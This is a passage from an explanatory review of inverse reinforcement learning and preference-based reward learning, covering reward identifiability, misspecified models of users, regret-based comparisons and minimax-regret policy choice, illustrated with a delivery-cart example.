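The behaviour reveals the first term, and the other two are shaping with Φ = −v. In the server problem, the policy supplies only 810 of the 900 numbers needed, because the probabilities in each of the 90 states must add up to 1, which leaves 90 numbers free.

Knowing the reward of one action in each state would determine those 90 values v(s), since it gives 90 linear equations for them. Route C does this for the cart, which is why ten noisy trips were enough to estimate both x and y. This also suggests combining methods, with bound queries used to measure the reward of one action per state and noisy demonstrations used to estimate the rest.

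Another way to remove the freedom is to assume that rewards depend only on the state, not the action. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), noisy behaviour then fixes the rewards up to an added constant, provided that shaping with a non-constant potential never produces another state-only reward. The depot and market meet this condition because staying and going lead to different places.

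Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories can't reveal shaping when all the trajectories start in the same state, because shaping changes every total by the same −Φ(s₀). Comparisons of trajectory fragments can reveal it because the fragments may start in different states. If both users compare one step of staying at the market with one step of staying at the depot, the first usually picks the market and the second picks each half the time. The short clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments are such fragments, but they lose this advantage if people judge a clip by where it is heading.

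All the rows with noisy choices assume that the system knows β. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so a system that doesn't know β can't learn the scale of the rewards from choices alone. For the cart, comparisons with C would then reveal β(x − 3) and β(y − 3) but neither x nor y.

The Bradley–Terry model fixes the values of a set of items only if a chain of comparisons connects them all and someone sets a zero point, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that this limits reward models too. Annotators who compare poems only with poems and essays only with essays don't show whether they would prefer a given poem to a given essay. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice probabilities alone can't separate reward from attention and default choices. Even the fully identified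 cases therefore depend on the assumed model of the user.

Error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones because they give only an order. If the true rewards are x = 6 and y = 5, comparing all three routes shows that A is better than B and B is better than C. The rewards consistent with that order cover 16.5 of the 48 units of area. If traffic then diverts half the trips along A onto C, setting out for A is worth 4.5 on average, so B is better. But x = 9 and y = 4 give the same order, and under those rewards setting out for A is worth 6 on average, so A is better.

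Bound queries avoid the ambiguity caused by shaping because each one concerns a single immediate reward. They also fix the scale and the zero point, but only by relying on a shared numerical scale. In a standard gamble, that scale comes from the values assigned to the two anchor deliveries.

### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same decision. For example, after one demonstration the cart can keep taking A even though x and y are unknown. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, unlimited data of most kinds is enough to compute an optimal policy. The exception is error-free comparisons of fragments, which are not enough in some tasks.

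The uncertainty about y stops being harmless when roadworks close A, since y may still be anything from 0 to 6. If the cart takes B and y is 0, the user loses 3 compared with taking C. If the cart takes C and y is 6, the user loses 3 compared with taking B.

A system with a uniform prior would do slightly better. Given that the user chose A, the probability that y is below 3 is 21/37.5, or 56%, and the average value of y is about 2.8, so C looks a little better than B. This evidence is weak and comes entirely from the prior and the original limits on x and y.

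A learned reward can also contain an error that shows up only after the environment changes. Suppose the system has learned the second reward for the depot and market when the first is the true one, and the road between them then closes. Setting off for the market now leaves the cart at the depot. The learned reward still gives 9 for each attempt, so the system values trying forever at 90 and staying put at 10. Under the true reward, each attempt earns nothing, so the user loses the 10 that staying put would have earned.

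Storing the reward by destination as well as by action would not solve the problem, because nobody had set off and failed to arrive before the closure. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that average in the new environment. The result holds for both perfect and noisy demonstrations, but only if rewards can vary with the next state.

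### Evidence from more than one environment

Observing the user after A closes can remove some of this ambiguity. The user must then choose between B and C, so one demonstration shows whether y is above or below 3. A second environment also helps in larger problems. Cao and colleagues prove that if two noisy users share a reward function but have different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies usually identify the reward up to an added constant. Each policy alone leaves one free number per state, but both sets of free numbers must produce the same reward for every state-action pair, which normally leaves only the constant undetermined.

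In the depot and market example, observing a second user with a different discount factor is enough to tell the two rewards apart. At γ = 0.4, a user with the first reward would stay at the depot, since staying is worth 1/0.6 = 1.67 and going is worth 0.4 × 2/0.6 = 1.33. A user with the second reward would still go. Noisy choices at both discount factors determine the rewards up to a constant.

A system may not need to identify the reward function fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that even a partially identified reward will transfer if the environments are sufficiently varied, with linearly independent transition matrices.

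### Repeated IRL: tasks designed by the system

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) turns this remedy into a method. The same user faces a series of tasks and in each maximises θ + R, where R is a reward supplied by the task and θ is the user's own reward. For a driver, R might reward parking in a space, while θ covers the general principles of good driving, such as not boxing in neighbouring cars. The system knows R and the environment but not θ.

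Rewards here depend only on the state, and each entry of θ lies between −1 and 1. Two versions of θ lead to the same best policies in every possible task exactly when they differ by a constant. Adding a constant changes the value of all policies equally. For the converse, take θ and θ′ that differ by more than a constant, and add the task reward R = −θ′ to each. Under θ′, every state then has a total reward of 0, so every policy is optimal. Under θ, some state i has a lower total reward than some state j, so if a task lets the user stay in i or move to j for good, only moving is optimal. Amin and colleagues remove the constant by setting θ to 0 in one reference state.

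If the system can design the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. It builds an environment where, from every state except the reference state, the user can either stay forever or move to the reference state and remain there forever. The reference state has reward 0, so a user who starts in s stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. This choice is equivalent to the bound query "is θ(s) ≥ b?" with b = −R(s). The system can set a different threshold in each state, and starting states are random, so a demonstration of the whole policy gives the answer to one bound query for every state at once.

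The system sets each threshold at the midpoint of the range of values not yet ruled out. Each entry of θ starts in an interval of length 2, and each demonstration halves all the intervals. After n demonstrations, the midpoints are within 1/2ⁿ of the true values, so an accuracy of ε takes O(log 1/ε) demonstrations. Seven demonstrations are enough for ε = 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

Tolls can do the same for the cart. With a toll of 3 on route A, a choice between A and C shows whether x ≥ 6. Suppose a task has two starting points, one offering A with this toll or C, and the other offering B or C without a toll. A demonstration from both points halves both ranges, reducing the rectangle from 48 units of area to 12. The toll is in the same units as the rewards, so it supplies the shared scale that bound queries need.

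The count of seven demonstrations understates the user's work, because each demonstration involves many decisions. In a problem with 90 states, the user makes 89 choices per demonstration, or 623 in all. They also have to act in artificial tasks and take the invented rewards seriously, which may be no easier than answering the questions directly.

### Repeated IRL: tasks chosen by nature

Usually the system can't choose its tasks. In the second version, nature picks each task, possibly adversarially, and the system proposes a policy. If the policy is within ε of the best one, the user accepts it. Otherwise the system has made a mistake, and the user demonstrates the best policy. The system may never identify θ, since nature could repeat one task forever, but in that case the system would also stop making mistakes. So Amin and colleagues bound the total number of mistakes.

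The system keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that contains θ, where d is the number of unknown rewards. In each task it acts as if the centre c were the truth. Let g be the visitation frequencies of its policy, scaled to add up to 1, and let f be those of the user's policy. When the system makes a mistake, two inequalities hold:

(θ + R)·(f − g) > ε
(c + R)·(f − g) ≤ 0

The first inequality means that the system's policy was more than ε worse for the user. The second means that this policy looked at least as good when the system chose it. Subtracting the second from the first gives (θ − c)·(f − g) > ε. The task reward cancels, leaving a flat cut through the centre of the ellipsoid, with θ on one side. The system discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half.

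Each new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one, a standard result in linear programming. With ten unknowns, each mistake removes at least 4.4% of the volume. This guaranteed reduction is far less than half because an ellipsoid fits loosely around a half-ellipsoid.

The volume can't shrink for ever. Any θ′ that a cut removes satisfies (θ − θ′)·(f − g) > ε. The absolute values of the entries of f − g add up to at most 2, so θ′ must differ from θ by more than ε/2 in some entry. Points closer than that always survive, and among them is a ball of radius ε/4. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d. Comparing the two volumes shows that the number of mistakes M satisfies

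M ≤ 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

which is O(d² log(d/ε)). For ten unknowns and ε = 0.1, this allows just over 1,000 mistakes, more than most users would tolerate. It is a worst case, though, and real tasks tend to resemble each other.

An adversary can go through the d rewards in turn, repeatedly asking whether each one is above the midpoint of its remaining range. Any system will be wrong about half the time, so every algorithm can be forced to make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. This lower limit is roughly a factor of d below the upper limit, so a better algorithm may exist.

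Amin and colleagues also cover a user who shows single trajectories instead of a whole policy. The user starts from the state where the system went wrong, because a trajectory from the beginning might never reach that state. One trajectory is a noisy sample of the user's frequencies, so the system averages over a batch of mistakes before each cut. This raises the limit on mistakes by a factor of about 1/ε².

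In an intermediate case, the environment is fixed and the system chooses only the task reward R. It can identify θ only if the available policies visit the states in sufficiently different proportions. If every policy visited every state equally often, no choice of R would let the system identify θ.

### Identification from structure and finite samples

A deadline can provide some of the information that a second environment would. At the last step, a user has no future rewards to consider, so noisy choices reveal the differences between immediate rewards. At earlier steps, choices also reflect the rewards that may follow. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward function stays the same throughout, this change in behaviour can identify it up to a constant, provided that the available actions lead to sufficiently varied state visits.

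*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) relaxes the assumption of a constant reward and looks for the reward function that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes over time. Its algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain it. The paper proves that this finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. However, a user whose tastes change often may behave in a way that a steadier reward also explains. The paper also gives a method for rewards built from a small number of unknown features. This method performed well in small grid environments, but its accuracy depends on how well the assumed structure fits the user's reward.

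Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the user's policy from a finite record of behaviour and use a least-squares rule to pick one reward from all those that fit. They prove how quickly their estimate approaches the chosen reward, but they don't try to find the true one, and they say that the rule doesn't remove the ambiguity. A very precise estimate can therefore still be a shaped version of what the user wants.

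The faster learning rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for IRL should be interpreted with similar care, because they weight errors in the reward by how strongly each one affects behaviour. A feature that hardly matters in the demonstrations may therefore keep a badly estimated weight, and that error will matter if a new environment makes the feature important.

The most useful kind of evidence also depends on how much of it can be collected. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops in a small simulated task. Demonstrations left the smallest set of feasible rewards when there were only five pieces of feedback, but comparisons did when feedback was unlimited. A perfect demonstration shows only that the best option beats the rest, while comparisons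 can also rank the rest.

Even unlimited feedback in one environment left some ambiguity about the reward. Larian and colleagues therefore first choose a varied set of environments, then choose the feedback within each. In their simulations, the resulting rewards led to much lower regret in new environments than the same amount of feedback spread evenly. However, their method is for a teacher who already knows the reward, while a system learning a user's reward has to choose its questions without knowing it.

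## Assumptions about how people choose and answer

A trip along route A shows that A is the best route only if the user chooses well. If the user always picked the worst route, the same trip would mean that x is at most 3 and no larger than y. That would leave 3.5 of the 48 units of area instead of 37.5, and the cart should avoid A. If the user took A out of habit, the trip would reveal nothing. Watching more trips doesn't show which kind of user this is, because all three kinds would take A every time.

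### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this problem is general and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve it. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. The person's policy is π = p(R). The argument has six steps:

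1. A system that only watches the person can at best learn π. Suppose it knows π perfectly, and the environment too.
2. Every reward function fits π. For any R, there is a planner that produces π whatever the rewards are.
3. So the system needs another reason to prefer one pair (p, R) to the rest. The obvious candidate is simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair.
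4. No pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself, because a program for the pair becomes a program for π with one short addition, which applies p to R.
5. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as π. One has a planner that always produces π and a reward of zero for everything. Another has a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
6. A sensible pair is more complex than these, because it also specifies which actions were mistakes and how bad they were.

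A system that prefers simple explanations will therefore favour absurd ones. It also can't determine the sign of the reward. If we reverse every reward and have the planner treat rewards as penalties, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. The system then can't distinguish someone who wants a thing from someone who wants to avoid it and always fails.

Observing the person in more environments removes much of the ambiguity caused by shaping, but it doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity about the planner, since a planner can make mistakes in every environment. Without assumptions about the planner, any policy the system follows has, under some reward function, at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

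One reply is that the argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no settled definition. But designing the language around the right answer requires knowing the answer, so this reply doesn't help much. Step 6 is more open to challenge, because they give evidence for it but no proof. For example, they note that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that the same person may change their mind when the question is presented differently.

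Another reply is that scientists also face rival theories that fit all the data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the argument, answers that two physical theories with identical predictions are equally useful, so we can use either. The choice matters for preferences, because a system that acts on R will behave very differently from one that acts on −R.

The best reply is that people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone, and that a system needs some of these too. A little outside knowledge can help a lot in telling a sensible user from a perverse one. Suppose the cart considers a user who picks the best route and one who picks the worst equally likely, and has a uniform prior over the rectangle. One trip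 along A then makes the sensible user more than ten times as likely as the perverse one, 37.5 to 3.5, because A was already likely to be good under the original limits. Armstrong and Mindermann's setup has no such limits, since every reward can lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

Asking the user questions raises the same problem, because an answer is also behaviour. A bound query is informative only if the system assumes that the user tries to answer correctly. A system could also learn the planner from data, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that researchers who tried this in 2019 ran into serious practical difficulties.

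### How far a wrong model misleads

The system needs some model of the user, and none will be exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identify these errors for a system with unlimited demonstrations. They use two standards for a harmless error. The learned reward must be sure to have the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, to rank all policies in the same order.

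| Model the system assumes | Best policies still right if | Ranking of all policies still right if |
|---|---|---|
| The user always acts optimally | The model is exactly right | Never, even if the model is right |
| Noisy choice at each step | The user's most frequent action in every state is really the best | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | No simple condition | Only the weight on varied behaviour is wrong |

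The assumption that users choose noisily at each step does the least harm when it is inaccurate. Suppose a user takes route A seven times, B twice and C once. Even if these choices don't follow the exponential formula, the system will still find the best route if that route is A. But it may rank B and C in the wrong order, which matters if A closes.

None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the transition probabilities. In the depot and market example, suppose the user's discount factor is 0.9 and the system assumes 0.89. The system can't rule out a reward function that differs from a correct one by shaping with γ = 0.89 and a potential of 0 at the depot and 1,000 at the market. At the true factor of 0.9, these shaping terms don't fully cancel. They leave (0.89 − 0.9) × 1,000 = −10 for every step that ends at the market, so a policy based on this reward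 would avoid the market, where the user wants to be.

Skalse and Abate (2024) later proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a wrong discount factor can cause a serious error, however close it is to the correct one. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. The distance can be 0.5, which they consider very large.

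These are worst cases. The shaped reward above has entries as large as 1,000, while the true rewards lie between 0 and 2, so a sensible limit on reward size would exclude it. Skalse and Abate agree that such limits may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward falls within them.

They also prove that two users can behave almost identically and still have very different rewards on this scale. Such a difference can matter little, because the scale ignores how large the rewards are. Suppose the cart can take only A or B. At β = 1, a user with x = 4.01 and y = 4 picks A 50.25% of the time, and a user with these values swapped picks it 49.75% of the time. Their rewards are as far apart as the scale allows, but mistaking one user for the other loses only 0.01 of reward per trip. The results about the discount factor are more worrying, because the loss there can be large.

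Real users depart from the standard models. They tend to mind a delay more if it starts now than if it starts later, and many dislike risk. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments in which wrong models of this sort led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

### Do people add up rewards or judge decisions?

Comparisons also need a model of the user, and most methods apply the Bradley-Terry model to the total reward in each clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals in two clips of equal length and β = 1, this gives

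P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. The regret of a clip is

G = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

where V*(s) is the long-run value of acting optimally from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the same value when the first action is a. The regret preference model is then

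P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₂ − G₁)))

When every action's outcome is certain, most of the terms in G cancel, leaving V*(start) minus the clip's total reward minus V*(end). Unlike the usual model, the regret model therefore depends on where a clip starts and ends.

The two models agree about the cart's three routes, because each trip starts in the same place and then ends. They can disagree about parts of a longer trip. Suppose a cart is four steps from a customer. Each step along the main road costs 1, and the delivery earns 10 and ends the trip, so the best possible value from here is 6. A smooth side road leads away from the customer, and each step along it costs only 0.5 in either direction. A user compares these two clips:

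| Clip | Total reward | Best value from its end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the customer | −2 | 8 | 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0 |
| Two steps down the side road | −1 | 5 | 6 − (−1 + 5) = 2 |

The usual model predicts that the user will prefer the side road 73% of the time. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the main road 88% of the time, which seems much more likely to be right for anyone who knows where the customer is.

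To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to steer a delivery van around a 10 by 10 grid. The researchers described the rewards as dollar amounts. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had small effects. The workers then compared pairs of short clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

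The regret model predicted these answers better than the usual summed-reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing scores 0.69). These losses correspond to giving the actual answer a probability of roughly 57% and 54% respectively, so neither model predicts individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to favour the clip that ended in a better position relative to its start, which the summed-reward model can't explain.

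Knox and colleagues used the summed-reward model and the regret model to learn reward functions from the same answers. Both led to nearly optimal driving when they used most of the data, and the regret model did so more often with small samples. Some of the data came from a second round of questions, added only to help the summed-reward model. Without that round, the summed-reward model did worse than driving at random. The task was simple and its outcomes didn't depend on chance, so the results don't test the claim that people judge a decision by its quality and ignore luck. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks.

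If people do answer by regret, unlimited comparisons reveal which policies are best, even if the answers contain no errors. Answers based on summed reward may not reveal this. For example, when a task can end early, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy without changing any comparison between clips of equal length. But regret-based answers can't distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, because shaping changes V* and Q* in a state by the same amount and so leaves every regret unchanged. The two users in the depot and market example would therefore answer every comparison alike, and the system couldn't tell which reward would still be right after the road closed.

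### Assuming the wrong model of comparisons

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people answer by regret but the system assumes that they add up rewards, the system learns advantages, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), and uses them as rewards. In the example above, each step towards the customer gets 0 and each step down the side road gets −1.

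If the estimates are perfect, the mistake is harmless in that environment. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others have less, so a policy that maximises total advantage still chooses the best actions. This may be why the usual model works so well in practice even though it fits people's answers poorly.

But estimates contain errors, and comparisons of equal-length clips don't fix the zero point. Suppose the cart can also wait, with a reward of −1 per step, which gives waiting an advantage of −1. If the learned numbers are all 1.1 too high, the predicted answers don't change, but waiting now has a reward of 0.1 per step. With no discounting, the cart will wait forever and never deliver anything. Knox and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. Treating advantages as rewards changed performance in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the direction of the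 change matched their prediction, which was based on whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop.

Knox and colleagues reduce the problem by extending clips past the end of the task, with zero reward for each extra step, which moves the zero point closer to its correct value. Another option is to take the action with the highest learned score in each state, without planning ahead. Knox and colleagues point out that developers of chat models already do something close to this when they treat each response as a separate one-step task. Ignoring later turns of the conversation is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, but makes sense if it is an advantage.

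*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the summed-reward model is still attractive because it is simpler to use and much research builds on it. The paper tries to influence people to answer the way the system assumes, instead of changing the system's assumptions to match how people answer.

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) uses the regret model from the start. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a result about policies that maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. If α is the size of the bonus, the best such policy π* satisfies

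Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = α log π*(a | s)

The system can therefore replace the advantages in the regret model with the log probabilities of the policy it is training. If + marks the clip that the user preferred and − the other one, the loss for one comparison is

−log σ( α Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺ | sₜ⁺) − α Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻ | sₜ⁻) )

CPL needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss resembles DPO's but sums over the steps of a clip, so CPL also works for tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy given unlimited answers from a user who follows the regret model.

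In simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images, CPL matched earlier methods that used reinforcement learning, and it trained 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With denser comparisons, it beat them on five of six tasks. When data is limited, many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged, so Hejna and colleagues add a term that discourages such policies. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL.

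### One model for many kinds of feedback

Besides giving demonstrations and comparisons, users reveal what they want when they correct a robot's movements, give ratings or press stop buttons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan describe all such feedback with one framework, reward-rational choice, which treats whatever the user does as a noisy choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour. For example, if a dispatcher calls the cart back from route B and sends it along C, the system can treat this as a choice of C over B, which suggests that y is below 3.

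The system still has to guess what the options were. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, which found that a wrong guess is sometimes catastrophic. If an accident on B forced the dispatcher to call the cart back, the system can learn nothing about y from the recall.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, point out that the framework doesn't by itself provide a practical way to learn from large amounts of mixed feedback. Their method gives each kind of feedback its own formula for the probability of what the user did:

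- For comparisons, it applies the Bradley-Terry model to total rewards.
- For demonstrations, it applies noisy choice at each step.
- For ratings, it adds random error to a trajectory's total reward and reports which of several intervals the result falls into. The intervals can have different widths, because people don't space their ratings evenly.
- For stops, it makes the user more likely to intervene as the shortfalls in the behaviour add up.

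If Δₜ is the shortfall Q*(sₜ, best action) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ), the chance that a user who has not yet intervened does so at step τ is

1 − exp(−λ Σₜ ρ^(τ−t) Δₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps up to τ, λ measures how strict the user is, and ρ makes older mistakes count for less. On the side road above, each step falls short by 1. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the user stops the cart after the first step with a probability of 39% and, failing that, after the second with a probability of 63%.

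MAVRL combines the evidence by multiplying these probabilities and updating a single distribution over reward functions by Bayes' rule, so nobody has to decide by hand how much a rating should count relative to a demonstration. Exact updating would be far too slow, so a neural network learns an approximation that gives each state-action pair an estimated reward and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A second network estimates the long-run values needed in the formulas for demonstrations and stops.

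Baur and colleagues report that combining types of feedback worked better than using one type alone, and that the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment. But they simulated the feedback, so the tests don't show how well the four formulas describe people. The formulas also rely on two different theories of the user, because they assume that the user judges comparisons by total reward but presses the stop button because of regret. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that mistakes in one kind of feedback are independent of mistakes in another, which is false if the user has misunderstood the task.

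### Users who are still learning

All these models assume that the user already knows what each option is worth, but a dispatcher who is new to the city may not. Suppose x = 6, y = 1 and β = 1, and the dispatcher splits the first ten trips evenly between A and B before settling on A. If the next 90 trips all go along A, the totals are 95 trips along A and five along B. Because the system treats the five exploratory trips along B as evidence that the dispatcher likes B, it infers a difference in reward of log(95/5) = 2.9 instead of 5.

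*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a system can infer from such a user. It first assumes only that the user's average loss per step falls to zero over time. The system can then do nearly as well as the user by treating the user's latest action in each state as the best one. In a one-state task like the cart's, the system's total loss exceeds the upper bound on the user's cumulative regret by at most a constant.

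However, the system isn't guaranteed to learn the rewards themselves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating them, there is a user of this kind for whom the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps. This makes sense because a user who has settled on A may never show how much worse B is.

The system can learn more if the user makes noisy choices based on estimates that gradually approach the true values. In the one-state case, it can infer the rewards from how often the user takes each action, provided that it knows β and the sum of all the rewards. Its average error shrinks over time because the early, uninformed choices become a smaller share of the total. This again assumes something about the user, that they keep trying inferior options often enough to reveal the values of those options.

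### One wrong answer

Even a user who knows exactly what they want may give a wrong answer. Suppose the true rewards are x = 4 and y = 6, so B is the best route. The system asks "is x ≥ 6?" and the user wrongly says yes, which happens about 12% of the time at β = 1. A system that treats answers as certain concludes that x lies between 6 and 10, which makes A at least as good as the other routes under every remaining reward. It then certifies that A has zero regret, stops asking questions and loses 2 units of reward on every trip.

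Asking more questions wouldn't fix the error. If the user correctly said that B is better than A, the only reward left would be x = 6 and y = 6. If the user then correctly said that x is below 5, no reward would be left. That contradiction would show that something went wrong, but not which answer to discard.

One remedy is an error margin. With a margin of 2, the system treats "yes, x ≥ 6" as x ≥ 4, which leaves 36 units of area instead of 24 and keeps the true rewards. The system may still choose A, but the remaining rewards now include some under which A is worse than B by as much as 2. The margin allows for errors in answers, as Kim and colleagues' limits allow for imperfect demonstrators. It has the same weakness, since a margin of 1 would still have excluded the true rewards and a very large one would make the question useless.

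Probabilistic updating doesn't need a cut-off. With a uniform prior and β = 1, the user's yes leaves a 17% chance that x is below 6. The chance that B is better than A falls from 17% to 3%, but not to zero, so later answers can raise it again. β determines how quickly they can. A system that overestimates the user's reliability treats the answers as almost certain.

The system can also repeat the question and take the majority answer. If the user's errors are independent, three answers cut the chance of a wrong result from 12% to 4%, and five cut it to 1.4%. Repetition helps less with close calls. If x were 5.5, three answers would reduce the chance of error only from 38% to 32%. Repetition doesn't help if the user has misunderstood the scale, because they will make the same mistake each time.

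Weng and colleagues get a similar benefit by pooling answers to different questions instead of repeating the same ones. Their system learns the values of ranked reward levels from a tutor who is sometimes wrong, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the answers so far. To measure its uncertainty, it draws many random samples from those answers with replacement and refits the model to each sample, which gives a range of plausible values for every reward level. When the system has to compare two collections of rewards, it uses the model's prediction if all the plausible values favor the same collection, and asks the tutor otherwise.

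They tested this on random problems with 100 to 500 states. The system needed the tutor for at most about a fifth of its comparisons, and it lost less than 1% on average compared with a learner that used the true rewards. However, each run lasted 100,000 steps with at least one comparison per step, so asking the tutor about even a tenth of the comparisons would mean at least 10,000 questions, far more than a person would answer.

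## Choosing a policy while the reward is still uncertain

A delivery can't always wait until the user has answered enough questions. If the cart has to leave knowing only that x lies between 2 and 10 and y between 0 and 6, it needs a rule for choosing a route. Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret, which they define in three stages, with f and g as the visitation frequencies of achievable policies and ℛ as the feasible reward set:

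Regret: R(f, r) = max over g of (r·g − r·f)

Max regret: MR(f, ℛ) = max over r in ℛ of R(f, r)

Minimax regret: MMR(ℛ) = min over f of MR(f, ℛ)

This is a kind of game in which the system picks a policy, then an imaginary adversary picks the reward and the rival policy that maximize the system's loss. If the cart takes route A, the adversary sets x = 2 and y = 6 and picks B as the rival policy, for a loss of 4. The table gives the worst case for each of the three routes.

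| Route | Lowest value | Most it can lose to A | Most it can lose to B | Most it can lose to C | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | – | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 10 | – | 3 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 3 | – | 7 |

Minimax regret picks A, and no other route can turn out to be more than 4 better. Maximin uses only each route's lowest possible value, so it picks C because A might be worth just 2. Choosing C over A avoids a possible loss of 1 but risks a loss of 7.

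The cart can lower its max regret further by choosing at random. If it takes A with probability p and B otherwise, its average loss is 10(1 − p) when x = 10 and y = 0, and 4p when x = 2 and y = 6. The two losses are equal at p = 5/7, where each is 20/7, or about 2.9. Adding C to the mixture doesn't help. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a similar rule for choosing between two treatments, which is to pick the better one if the evidence settles which it is, and otherwise to randomise to balance the two possible mistakes.

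The value 20/7 is an average over the cart's random choice. On any single trip the cart may take B and lose 10, so a user with only one delivery might reasonably prefer a cart that always takes A.

### Finding the minimax-regret policy

With three routes we can check every case by hand. For a larger problem, Regan and Boutilier write the task as an optimisation:

minimise δ, subject to r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every achievable g and every r in ℛ

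The frequencies f must also satisfy the flow conditions for an achievable policy. Each constraint is linear in f and δ, but there are infinitely many. Only the corners of ℛ matter, because for a fixed f the regret is convex in r and so is largest at a corner. But there can still be far too many corners. If the system has an upper and a lower bound on each of 50 rewards, ℛ has 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a quadrillion.

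Regan and Boutilier therefore add constraints only as they need them, a technique called constraint generation:

1. A linear programme, the master problem, finds the best policy f using only the pairs of g and r collected so far. Its δ can't exceed the true minimax regret, because some constraints are missing.
2. A subproblem finds the reward and the rival policy that make the regret of f as large as possible.
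3. If that regret equals δ, then f is optimal. Otherwise the system adds the new pair to the master problem and repeats.

For the cart, starting from route A, this takes three rounds:

| Round | Policy | δ in the master problem | True max regret | Constraint added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 4 | B is best at x = 2, y = 6 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 10 | A is best at x = 10, y = 0 |
| 3 | A 5/7, B 2/7 | 20/7 | 20/7 | None |

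In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the gap between δ and the true max regret shrank quickly in the early rounds, so a system short of time can stop before the end with a reasonable policy.

The subproblem is the slow part. It has to choose r and g together, and their product r·g makes the problem non-convex. Regan and Boutilier get round this by describing the rival policy with a variable I(s, a), which is 1 if the rival takes action a in state s and 0 if it doesn't:

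maximise α·V − r·f, subject to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(t | s, a) V(t)

V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(1 − I(s, a))

Σₐ I(s, a) = 1, with r in ℛ

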